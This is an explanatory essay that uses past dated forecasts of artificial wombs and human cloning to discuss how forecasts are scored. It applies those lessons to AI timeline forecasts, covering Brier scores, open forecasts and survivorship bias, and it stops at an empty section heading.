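# What past forecasts of artificial wombs, cloning and gene therapy say about AI timelines

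## What counts as a forecast, and when has one failed?

For about a century, biologists, expert panels, company founders and journalists have predicted when artificial wombs, human cloning and gene therapy would arrive. Researchers now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Many of the dates predicted for the biomedical technologies have passed, so we can compare them with what happened. That makes the biomedical forecasts a candidate reference class for AI timelines, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate how a new case will turn out.

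A dated forecast is a statement that a specified event will happen by or around a stated time. Its horizon is the time between when it was made and that date, so a forecast made in 1970 for 1990 has a horizon of twenty years.

### The biology

An artificial womb is a device that keeps a fetus alive and growing outside the body. In pregnancy, the placenta takes oxygen and nutrients from the mother's blood, passes them along the umbilical cord and carries waste back. Matt Kemp's team in Perth, Australia, is testing a substitute for the placenta in sheep. According to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026), two perspex blocks, each about the size of a Rubik's Cube, connect to the fetus at the navel and exchange gases with its blood, which the fetal heart circulates without a pump. Kemp wants to give premature babies another three or four weeks of growth.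 This is partial ectogenesis, which supports an already developed fetus for part of gestation. Full ectogenesis, from fertilisation to birth outside a body, is a much larger task because the device would also have to replace the womb while the embryo implants, builds its placenta and forms its organs.

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect eggs from the ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in the womb a few days later. Only about the first week of a nine-month process happens outside the body. The old newspaper phrase "test-tube baby" could mean either an IVF birth or full ectogenesis, in which the whole pregnancy takes place outside the body. Anybody checking an old forecast that uses the phrase has to find out which event its author meant.

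Nuclear transfer is the usual method of cloning. A researcher removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of another cell, and starts the egg dividing with an electrical pulse or a chemical. If the donor nucleus came from an adult's skin cell, many of its genes are switched off, and the egg has to reset them before an embryo can develop. Reproductive cloning means placing the embryo in a womb and bringing it to birth. The newborn would share the donor's nuclear genome, much as an identical twin does. Researchers can also stop at a ball of cells in the dish and take stem cells from it, so a forecast of "the first human clone" needs to specify whether it means an embryo or a birth.

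Somatic gene therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Doctors often deliver a working copy of a gene, or the tools for repairing a faulty one, inside a virus that can no longer cause disease. Sometimes they take cells out, alter them in the laboratory and put them back. Somatic gene therapy is not a reproductive technology, but it belongs in the comparison because there are many dated forecasts about it.

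Germline editing changes genes in embryos, eggs or sperm. Every cell that descends from the edited one carries the change, including the future person's own eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it, along with any mistakes. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its repair technology on cells and wants to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in human embryos outweigh the risks.

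### What an AI date refers to

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test that AI can pass in any of several ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, in 2016. Or it could power surveillance, weapons or something similar that drives the transition directly. None of these requires the full range of human abilities. For example, a system that only read papers, formed hypotheses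 and designed experiments might qualify.

The threshold for "transformative AI" is higher than many readers suppose. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On the six measures of human well-being and power that Muehlhauser charted, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the change after the Black Death or either world war. Muehlhauser also allows the effects to arrive after the forecast date, as long as they are more or less settled by then, which will cause disputes when the date comes. Other writers define the term differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of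 them somewhat ambiguous. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

"Human-level AI" compares machines with workers, regardless of the effect on society, and its definition also varies. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a lower threshold for some respondents, with machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

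Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked one question about machines doing every task and another about machines doing every occupation. The answers were about 70 years apart, with an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, though they should nearly match because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the occupations question followed others about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, though the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Even for the all-tasks milestone, people who named a year for a 50% chance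 put it 17 years away, while people who gave a chance for each of several fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away.

Automating AI research is a narrower event that could come well before the others. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They think it will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had forecast the date of another event, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

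A laboratory could pass all of these points before the wider economy had changed much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguish the date when a capability first exists, the date when people widely use it, and the date when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or geopolitics. An AI researcher who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 can both be right. The length of these gaps is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In medicine, too, a first success in sheep, a first patient and routine hospital use come at different dates.

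### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires knowing the event, the date, the probability and any condition attached. The event is the hardest part to define. The headline of a 2026 Spanish news story from Europa Press, *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días*, describes an artificial placenta in which premature fetuses can survive 21 days, but does not give the species. Someone who had forecast "an artificial placenta by 2026" could claim success, while a critic who took the forecast to mean a device in hospitals could call it a failure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda that draws on a poll of experts, calls for well-specified targets that people can check without ambiguity.

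Once the event is clear, a common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the idea in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He thought meteorologists had argued about how to check forecasts for half a century partly because they could not agree on a scale.

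Suppose that in 2000 a panel gives a 70% chance that some clinic will use a certain device within ten years. If no clinic has used it by 2010, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If one has, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring the gap also penalizes exaggeration. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

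A miss at 70% does not show that the panel was wrong, because three in ten such forecasts should miss. With enough forecasts, we can check the panel's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If it made ten forecasts at 70% and seven came true, its calibration looks good. If only two came true, it was badly overconfident, and its average score would be 0.41. An unhedged forecast that something will happen "by 1990", however, has failed if it has not happened by the first day of 1991.

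A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If the panel had said 70% "if animal tests succeed" and the tests had failed, its forecast would be void, neither right nor wrong. Lifland and colleagues attach such a condition to their 2027 date, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That is reasonable, but "substantial" is vague, and a vague condition can excuse any miss, so a scorer should decide whether the condition held before checking whether the event happened. A forecaster who attached no condition about the law has still missed the date if a ban delayed the work by ten years, though whether science, law or publicity caused a miss is a separate question.

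Some statements with a year in them do not belong on this scale. A novelist who sets a story in 2050, for example, may have no particular beliefs about the real 2050. A hope, such as Origin Genomics' wish to show that embryo editing is worth its risks, becomes a forecast only when somebody adds a date and expects it to happen by then. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group, lists different methods for checking definite, probabilistic and worded forecasts. A probability can have a Brier score, but a date without odds can only be a hit or a miss, because reading it as 100% certainty would penalize a casual remark as though it were a considered bet.

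### Open forecasts

An open forecast is one whose event has not yet happened, so only its minimum delay is known. Suppose someone forecast in 1970 that a technology would arrive by 1990. If it still hasn't arrived in December 2026, the date was wrong by at least 36 years, and the technology may never arrive. Averaging only the forecasts whose events have happened leaves out the slowest cases and makes delays look shorter than they are. Recording the open forecast's delay as exactly 36 years also understates it. The correct entry is "at least 36 years", and the delay ratio, the time an event has taken divided by its horizon, is also a minimum.

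Other forecasts have not reached their date. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, so the year to check is 2036. If it hasn't arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence against the estimate, since events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. Nobody could compute an exact score either, because a belief of 60% would also count as "at least 10%". Xinhua reported in July 2026 that Kemp expected clinical use of artificial placentas to be at least 10 to 15 years away, which is also only a minimum. Clinical use in 2030 would prove that estimate wrong, but use in 2080, or no use ever, would not.

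All forecasts of general AI are still unresolved, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They add that a forecaster with a good record on precise, short-term questions may do badly on vague, long-term ones.

### Which forecasts people remember

The surviving record is a biased sample of what people expected, because newspapers print striking claims and later writers dig out the ones that turned out absurd. Suppose that in 1970, ninety of a hundred biologists expected no breakthrough before 2000 and never spoke to a reporter, while the other ten promised one by 1985. If no breakthrough came by 2000, a reader fifty years later would see only the ten failed forecasts and conclude that biologists were far too optimistic, though ninety of them were right. Correct forecasts also get forgotten, because they look obvious afterwards and nobody has a reason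 to quote them. Forecasts of "never" are left out of collections of dated forecasts because they have no date, even when events later proved them wrong.

Surveys fix part of this by recording everyone's answer at the time. They still depend on who replies, and Karnofsky worried that people who engage with questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would pull the dates earlier. Answers of "never" are also a problem in surveys. When Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they treated any answer beyond 5,000 years as "never". Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one such answer, and all fifteen gave it for AI that can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. The researchers left those answers out because they could not use "never" in a calculation. The median of the remaining answers is at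 roughly the 46th percentile of the whole group, which is a small shift. The late end of the range is affected more, because it loses about one respondent in eleven.

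## What was forecast about artificial wombs, and what happened?

### Haldane's student essay

One of the earliest dates for an artificial womb appears in *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1923), which put the birth of the first child grown outside a body in 1951. J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biologist, first read the work aloud on 4 February 1923 to the Heretics, a discussion society in the town. The date comes from an essay on twentieth-century biology that a fictional "rather stupid" undergraduate reads to a supervisor 150 years in the future. Haldane also coined the word "ectogenesis", according to Lancaster University's *Ectogenesis*, a short history of the idea.

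The student starts from real experiments. Heape had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another by 1901, and in 1913 Brachet had grown rabbit embryos in serum for some days. After that the history is invented. Haldane keeps rat embryos alive in serum for ten days in 1925, Clark succeeds with a pig in 1940, and Dupont and Schwarz produce a child in 1951. They take an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident, keep it alive in fluid for five years and fertilise several of its eggs. The hard part is feeding the embryo, which they solve only in the fourth year. France officially adopts the method and is producing 60,000 children a year with it by 1968. By the student's own time, which would be 2073, fewer than 30% of children in England are "born of woman".

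Haldane's story can be scored as a forecast because he expected ectogenesis to happen. Outside the story, he called it "neither impossible nor improbable", wrote that biology would probably be applied roughly as he had described, and insisted that recent work already foreshadowed every practical advance he had predicted.

Haldane himself may not have expected ectogenesis in 1951. In the same lecture he gave other dates in his own voice. He thought it fairly safe to say that light would cost a fiftieth of its price within 50 years, and he allowed about 120 years for a satisfactory diet made from coal and atmospheric nitrogen. For ectogenesis he left the dates to the student, whose essay also has a purple alga turning the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months in 1942. He added that exact prophecy about the details was almost hopeless. The fairest reading is that Haldane forecast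 ectogenesis without committing himself to the student's date. Anyone who scores the year should mark it as fiction and should not treat a miss as evidence of how well biologists judge their own field.

Haldane thought that prophets erred on the side of caution, citing H. G. Wells, who in 1902 gave his personal opinion that heavier-than-air flying machines would be of practical use in war by 1950. Italy used aeroplanes in its war in Libya in 1911, so this took about a fifth of the time Wells had allowed, a delay ratio of roughly 0.2. Haldane promised to make no prophecies rasher than Wells's, and predicted that his own would look timid within a generation. He had learned from aviation that technology arrives earlier than forecast, and he applied that lesson to embryos, where it did not hold.

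### Half of the forecast arrives

Haldane's process had two parts, fertilising the egg outside the body and growing the fetus there. On 25 July 1978 Louise Brown was born in Oldham, England, after Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe fertilised her mother's egg in a laboratory dish. That was 55 years after the lecture and 27 years after the date the student gave. The second part has not happened. Ireland notes in *To Be Born in a Bag*, a feature on current research, that all humans still begin their lives in a womb.

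The delay ratio depends heavily on which part of the forecast is scored. Haldane's student had a horizon of 28 years. If IVF counts as the event, it took about 55 years and the ratio is about 2. If the event is a child who never spent time in a womb, nearly 104 years have passed and the ratio is at least 3.7. Haldane explicitly described nine months of growth in fluid, so IVF does not fulfil the forecast, but it does show that a forecaster can be right about one component of a technology and far off on the rest. Even the fertilisation happened differently from the story, because IVF doesn't need an ovary growing in a tank.

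Haldane was better at predicting how people would react. He argued that every biological invention tends to begin as a "perversion" and end as a ritual that nobody questions, and gave milking a cow as an example. IVF has followed much of that course. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe in 1971, partly on ethical grounds, and Edwards won the Nobel Prize in 2010. In the student's essay, the Pope issues a bull against ectogenesis in 1960, nine years after the first ectogenetic birth. The Vatican issued its instruction rejecting IVF in 1987, also nine years after the first IVF birth. The matching interval is surely a coincidence, but Haldane correctly predicted that there would be opposition and that it would fail to stop the technique.

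### The animal experiments before 2017

According to Lancaster University, Emanuel Greenberg obtained the first patent for an artificial uterus in 1955. A patent doesn't show when a device will reach hospitals, and decades later hospitals were still not using artificial wombs.

In a briefing paper, the FDA (2023), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, traces the idea of supporting very premature babies with an artificial placenta back more than fifty years. Researchers wanted to use extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns it. But the vessels of the umbilical cord clamped shut when handled, blood clotted in the circuit, infections set in, and the fetal heart and circulation failed.

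Some groups still made substantial progress. In the early 1990s, Yoshinori Kuwabara's team at Juntendo University in Tokyo kept goat fetuses alive for about three weeks by connecting the umbilical vessels to an oxygenator. The best result a Barcelona group announced for sheep in July 2026 was about as long. The animals' condition afterwards has improved a great deal, but survival times have increased very little in thirty years.

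Artificial wombs developed slowly partly because ordinary medicine improved. According to the FDA, research on them slowed as doctors gained better ventilators, surfactant (a substance that keeps immature lungs from collapsing) and steroids to give mothers before a premature birth. These saved many of the babies the device was meant for. Interest revived only over the past few decades, when researchers began to worry that the gains from conventional care were levelling off. A forecaster in 1970 would have needed to predict progress in competing treatments as well as in artificial wombs.

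### The Philadelphia lambs

In April 2017 Alan Flake, a fetal surgeon at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues published results from a device that the press called the "biobag" and the team later named EXTEND. It copies the gas exchange, circulation and surroundings that a fetus has in the womb.

A fetus gets its oxygen from the placenta, and its lungs are full of fluid. Much of its blood bypasses the lungs and liver through two short vessels and an opening between the upper chambers of the heart. At birth the lungs fill with air, the oxygen level jumps and these shortcuts begin to close. The lungs of a baby born at 23 weeks are not ready for this change, so doctors use a ventilator, and its pressure and oxygen damage the lungs faster than they can grow.

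The Philadelphia device is designed to prevent the changeover from starting. Swetlitz (2017), in *Artificial womb keeps premature lambs alive for weeks. Are humans next?*, describes how Flake opens the ewe's uterus as in a caesarean section, joins the ends of the lamb's umbilical cord to the artificial circuit, lifts the lamb out with the cord attached and places it in a plastic bag of fluid. The transfer takes about two minutes. The lamb's own heart then pushes its blood through the oxygenator and back. The device has no pump because a pump can overload a fetal heart, so the oxygenator has to offer very little resistance. The lamb's lungs stay full of fluid, and fresh artificial amniotic fluid runs continuously through the sealed bag to keep out infection. Devices of this type also need prostaglandin to keep the shortcuts open, heparin to prevent clots, and nutrients delivered straight into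 the blood.

Eight lambs spent three to four weeks in the most advanced version. The team then put them on ventilators for about twelve hours and killed them to examine their organs. Flake said their lungs worked about as well as those of normal lambs of the same age, and none had bled into the brain. One lamb survived after 25 days in an earlier version, and the team gave it to a farm because a researcher had grown attached to it. George Mychaliska, who had worked on similar systems for ten years, called the three to four weeks "outstanding". He had published one week of survival and had an unpublished result of two.

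Flake told Swetlitz for the same article that the next animal study should be done in two or three years and that a human trial should start in three, which means about April 2020. Swetlitz also reports the scientists' estimate that human trials were "at least three years away". The first forecast for human trials had proved wrong by the summer of 2020, but the second gave only a minimum and still holds. A writer who quotes only one of them can make the same scientists look rash or cautious.

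No trial started in 2020. In August 2025 the device had still been tested only on lambs, according to Live Science's *'Pregnancy robot from China' is fake*, and the team aimed to begin human trials "soon" but gave no year. A company, Vitara Biomedical, had taken on the device's development, while the Philadelphia researchers kept studying lambs. In a 2024 paper with colleagues at Duke University, they found that gene activity in the brains of lambs from the device resembled that of lambs that had stayed much longer in the womb. None of the accounts from 2025 and 2026 reports a human trial of this or any similar device. By July 2026, more than nine years had passed since Flake's three-year forecast, so the delay ratio was at least 3.

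### What the regulator wanted to know in 2023

On 19 September 2023 the FDA convened its Pediatric Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to discuss how a first trial in babies might be designed and whether it could be ethical. Both questions were still open three years after Flake's date had passed. Lancaster University's history calls the meeting the first step toward human trials, though approving a device was not on the agenda.

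The biggest problem was that lambs are poor stand-ins for premature babies. The Philadelphia lambs' lungs were at about the right stage, equivalent to those of a human fetus of 23 weeks or somewhat older. But the lambs weighed one to two kilograms, while a baby at the edge of survival weighs about 550 grams. The lambs' brains were also at a stage that human fetuses reach after 30 weeks. Bleeding in the brain is one of the gravest dangers for very premature babies because their brain vessels are fragile, so the fact that no lamb bled is much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Heparin, a blood thinner, adds to the concern. Among newborns on ECMO, bleeding inside the skull occurs in about 21% of premature babies, compared with 7% of those born at term.

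Results from smaller animals were less encouraging.

| System | Animals | Survival on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia (EXTEND) | lambs of 1.0–2.0 kg | up to 28 days |
| Michigan | lambs of 2.5–5.1 kg | 17 days on average |
| Japan and Western Australia (EVE) | lambs of 0.6–0.7 kg | 5 days, the planned length of the study |
| Toronto | miniature pigs of about 0.74 kg | about 11 hours on average; about 46 hours after the team added a pump |

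The Toronto group chose pigs because their umbilical cord is more like a human one. The first animals all deteriorated because too little blood flowed through the circuit. The EVE team did much better with lambs of a similar weight, though one of the seven suffered brain damage after an accidental blockage stopped the flow for five minutes. When the team tested ten lambs exposed to inflammation in the womb, which is closer to what many premature babies have been through, two died and three had damage to the white matter of the brain. Monkeys and baboons resemble humans more closely, and the FDA was considering them. But a baboon fetus with lungs at the right stage weighs less than 500 grams, its vessels are hard to connect, and its heart is too weak to push blood through the circuit.

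It is also unclear which babies should be treated first. With active treatment, about 70% of babies born at 24 weeks survive, about 56% at 23 weeks and 30% at 22 weeks. The FDA also reports that most survivors of extreme prematurity have moderate or severe developmental impairment at around age two, so there is much to gain. But a baby at 24 weeks would give up a good chance of survival on ordinary care to enter a trial of an unproven machine, while a baby at 22 weeks, who has less to lose, has the smallest vessels and the weakest heart. Conventional care also keeps improving, which raises the standard the device has to beat. Survival at 23 weeks or less rose from about 30% in 2009 to about 42% in 2018.

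In 2017, getting from a healthy lamb to a human trial seemed to be a matter of finishing the device, but it took longer to produce evidence from animals that differ from babies in the respects that matter most. This doesn't mean that Flake's team did poor work.

### A robot "by next year"

In August 2025 news sites around the world reported that a Chinese company was about to sell a humanoid robot that could carry a pregnancy from conception to birth. The most specific forecast date was in the headline of a Vice article of 25 August, *Robot With Artificial Womb Could Give Birth to Humans by Next Year* (Fike, 2025). Fike wrote that a scientist named Zhang Qifeng was close to finishing a prototype. Fike's source was a Korean outlet, Chosun Biz, which was quoting a Chinese one, Kuai Ke Zhi.

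Futurism traced the story's sources, using earlier work by the fact-checking site Snopes. Chosun's report of 11 August seems to have set off the worldwide coverage. Kuai Ke Zhi had no detectable presence online, and the only trace of the video interview was one screenshot. Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, which had supposedly awarded Zhang a doctorate, told Snopes and Live Science that nobody of that name had earned one there and that it had no such research. Futurism concluded that the story was fabricated.

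The story appeared a little earlier in Chinese newspapers. The Asia Business Daily's *Combination of Incubator and Robot* attributes it to outlets including Xinjingbao, the Beijing News, on 11 August. East View Press summarises an August interview with Zhang in the Xiaoxiang Morning Herald, and adds that the news drew more than 120 million views within hours. So somebody probably made the claim to Chinese reporters, although his credentials were false or at least unconfirmed. Critics in China immediately pointed out that he had no animal experiments.

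As the story spread, the predicted date moved closer and the predicted event became harder to achieve. In East View's summary, Zhang promises a prototype in two to three years. In the Asia Business Daily, the prototype is due within one year. On 12 August, Ngo (2025) reported in *China to debut world's first pregnancy humanoid robot in 2026* that the company would release the robot within a year, and according to Fike's headline it could be giving birth by then. Fike's claim does not follow from Ngo's, since a robot that went on sale in August 2026 could not deliver a baby before the spring of 2027. The coverage should be recorded as one unsupported announcement, with a date that differs between the earliest accounts, and not as a separate forecast from each outlet.

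Real research made the story more plausible. Fike mentions the 2017 lambs, adds "But those were lambs", and goes on to building humans in machines. How much of pregnancy each machine replaces is a more important difference than the species, which Fike treats as the main obstacle. EXTEND would take a baby born at 23 weeks or later and support it until about 28 weeks, and its developers have stressed that they do not aim to make survival possible any earlier. Doctors count weeks of pregnancy from the last menstrual period, so an IVF embryo is transferred to the womb at around week 3. No device has replaced the mother between week 3 and week 23, when the placenta and all of the organs form.

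Specialists disagree on what a machine for those weeks would have to do. Harvey Kliman, who directs a placental research unit at Yale, told Live Science that the embryo might not need to implant in anything and could float in fluid like a tomato plant grown in water. Lusine Aghajanova, a fertility specialist at Stanford, thought implantation was essential and the machine would need some substitute for the lining of the womb. They were closer on other problems. For roughly the first eight weeks, glands in the womb feed the embryo in a low-oxygen environment, because the mother's oxygen-rich blood would damage its dividing cells. The machine would have to reproduce that, switch to a richer supply at the right moment, and then run for months without letting in an infection. Kliman considered infection the biggest problem.

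People easily confuse the two machines because they call both "artificial wombs." The FDA notes that even the scientific literature uses terms inconsistently. Its own paper uses "artificial womb" only for a system with a fluid-filled enclosure, and "artificial placenta" for the part that handles the blood. The Michigan device has no bag. The baby would lie in an ordinary incubator, with fluid in its lungs and a circuit attached to its blood vessels. Calling this an artificial womb in a headline suggests something much closer to Haldane's tank. The Metro, a British newspaper, even covered *Ectolife*, a fictional online video of a baby factory, as if it were real.

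### The dates on offer in 2026

In July 2026 two groups working on similar devices gave dates that sounded very different. The first was fetaLife, a project at BCNatal, a fetal medicine centre in Barcelona. Its main funder, the "la Caixa" Foundation, reports in *The BCNatal fetaLife project for the most extremely premature babies* (2026) 21 days of survival in sheep and a first human study scheduled for 2028–2029, "subject to the necessary investment". The team has shown that an animal can leave the fluid and start to breathe. One sheep, Gaia, was more than a year old and had developed normally. The project began in 2021, has received €7.65 million from the foundation, and set up a company in 2025 to bring the device to hospitals. Its next tasks are to adapt the equipment to humans with an industrial partner and to prepare the ethical and legal case for a trial.

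In the same month, Matt Kemp, whose group in Perth works on the EVE system, gave his estimate of at least 10 to 15 years. He said each refinement was still revealing new technical challenges, according to Xinhua.

These forecasts could both be right, because Kemp was talking about clinical use, which comes after successful trials, while fetaLife's date is for the first study. If that study starts in 2029, and further trials and approval take seven or eight years, hospitals would begin using the device in about 2036 or 2037, at the early end of Kemp's range. The fetaLife team has some reason to choose an early date, because its schedule appears in a funder's announcement of a project that is looking for more partners, and investors need a timetable. That does not show that the date is wrong.

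| Forecast | Event | Date named | Position in 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane's fictional student, 1923 | first child from full ectogenesis | 1951 | has not happened | at least 3.7 |
| Haldane's fictional student, 1923 | 60,000 such births a year in France | 1968 | has not happened | at least 2.3 |
| Haldane's fictional student, 1923 | under 30% of English children "born of woman" | 2073 | not yet due | none yet |
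| Flake, 2017 | first human trial of partial ectogenesis | 2020 | none reported by July | at least 3 |
| fetaLife, 2026 | first human study of partial ectogenesis | 2028–2029 | not yet due | none yet |
| Kemp, 2026 | clinical use of an artificial placenta | 2036–2041 at the earliest | not yet due | none yet |

Only Flake's row in the table holds a real forecast that has come due. Its ratio comes from one scientist and one device, so multiplying fetaLife's horizon by three to predict a first trial in 2034 would be a mistake. Still, fetaLife has given itself two to three years, about what Flake allowed in 2017, and it too starts from lambs that have done well for about three weeks. In that time it would have to adapt the device to much smaller patients and satisfy regulators who face the same difficulty with animal evidence. Its forecast also depends on investment, but the announcement does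 not say how much is necessary, so that condition needs to be specified before 2029.

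## What was forecast about cloning, and what happened?

### Frogs, and the forecasts they prompted

Forecasts of human cloning grew out of experiments on amphibians. Embryologists wanted to know whether cells lose genes as they specialise or only stop using them. In 1938 the German embryologist Hans Spemann published a relevant experiment on salamanders. *Cellular reprogramming for understanding and treating human disease*, a review, describes how he tied a hair around a newly fertilised egg so that the nucleus lay on one side. When that side had divided into 16 cells, he loosened the hair and let one nucleus slip across. The empty half began to divide too, and he ended up with twin salamanders. Spemann wondered whether a nucleus from an adult could also restart development, but he didn't know how to test this.

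In Philadelphia in 1952, Robert Briggs and Thomas King moved nuclei from early frog embryos into other frog cells. In Oxford, John Gurdon later used cells from the lining of the intestine, which were already specialised. By 1966 some of his transplants had grown into fertile frogs. The summary printed above Gurdon (1968), *Transplanted Nuclei and Cell Differentiation*, says that the nucleus came from "a frog's intestine", but the donors were tadpoles.

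*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025), a history of every species cloned so far, reports that nobody has yet produced a healthy adult amphibian from an adult's cell. Such embryos usually stop developing at an early stage, and only one of Gurdon's survived to just past metamorphosis. The frog experiments that made human cloning look close had therefore never produced a healthy adult from an adult's cell, which cloning a grown person would require.

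In 1964, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford, listed cloning in *A crisis in evolution* among the technical problems "about to be solved". He described the prototype as the transfer of a nucleus from an "adult tissue cell" into an amphibian egg, which sometimes developed normally, but this overstated the results in frogs. He noted that nobody had tried it in a mammal. Two years later he wrote in *The American Naturalist* that there was "nothing to suggest any particular difficulty" about doing it in mammals or people, and that there would be little delay between the first demonstration and its use.

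He attached no year to either remark, so neither is a dated forecast, but the press supplied dates. Reason's *The New Biology* (1972) reported that Lederberg thought human cloning "only a few years away", and credited two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, James Bonner and Robert Sinsheimer, with estimates of fifteen years and as little as ten. These are second-hand reports that omit the original wording and conditions, so they should not be scored. The magazine's own argument is more useful, because it shows why so many people thought cloning was near. Biologists could transplant nuclei in frogs, doctors could fertilise human eggs in a dish, and an embryo had briefly implanted in a volunteer's womb. The article said that putting a donor nucleus into a human egg was "generically" the same operation as in frogs.

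Gurdon was more cautious than the people who based forecasts on his experiment. In 1968 he told the *New York Times* reporter Walter Sullivan that the mechanics would be formidable, because mammalian eggs are far smaller and more delicate than frogs' eggs. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across and has less than a thousandth of the volume of a frog's. Sullivan also reported, in *Miraculous Mysteries Of The Cell*, that Gurdon regarded it as an open question whether a human egg could switch a body cell's genes back on.

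### Watson's fifty years

The best-known dated forecast came from James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA. After testifying to Congress in January 1971, he published a version of his testimony in *The Atlantic* as *Moving Toward the Clonal Man* (Watson, 1971). In a sentence quoted in India Environment Portal's *Humans may follow* (1999), he wrote that a cloned human being would "most likely" be born within 20 to 50 years, and sooner if some nation actively promoted it.

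The window ran from 1991 to 2021 without a verified birth. More than 55 years have passed since the forecast, so the delay ratio is at least 1.1 measured against the end of the window and at least 2.7 measured against the start. The forecast missed, but it has no Brier score because "most likely" implies better than even odds without giving a number.

Watson did much better on the science. The first mammal cloned from an adult cell was born 25 years after his essay, near the early end of his range. He also wanted to prevent the event he predicted, or at least have the public decide on it first. He called for national and international committees, and Reason reports that he suggested Congress might have to "take steps quickly" to make such work illegal. If a forecast fails because governments acted on a warning like that, the failure doesn't reflect badly on the forecaster.

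Seven years later Watson had changed his mind about the date. In April 1978 he told *People* magazine that the cloning of a man would "certainly not" happen "in any of our lifetimes", and that he couldn't predict when anyone would clone even a mouse. Watson died in November 2025, so this second forecast was right about his own lifetime, but it could still prove wrong for younger readers of the magazine. Teruhiko Wakayama and colleagues in Honolulu cloned a mouse in 1997.

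### The clone in Montana

Watson was reacting to *In His Image: The Cloning of a Man*, a book that the American science writer David Rorvik published in 1978 as non-fiction. Rorvik said he had helped a millionaire he called Max hire scientists, and that a surrogate mother had already given birth to Max's clone. He named no participants and offered no testable evidence.

Biologists dismissed it almost at once, because it would have required secretly solving several problems that nobody had solved in any mammal. In a 1978 article republished by Synapse (2026), a newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco, researchers pointed out that even the cloning of an adult frog from an adult's nucleus was in dispute. One of them, asked when to expect a human clone, said this was harder to answer than how soon doctors could cure cancer. He correctly thought it depended on whether an adult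 human nucleus could revert, within days, to a state that would support an embryo, and nobody could have predicted when that question would be answered.

Briggs told a congressional hearing that May that cloning in humans or any other animal might never occur. Derek Bromhall, a British researcher, sued, saying the book had used his name and his work on rabbit embryos to make the story believable. In 1981 a federal judge in Philadelphia found that the book was a fraud and a hoax, and the publisher settled with Bromhall the next year. Rorvik never produced a child for a blood test, which would have resolved the question in 1978.

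### "Biologically impossible"

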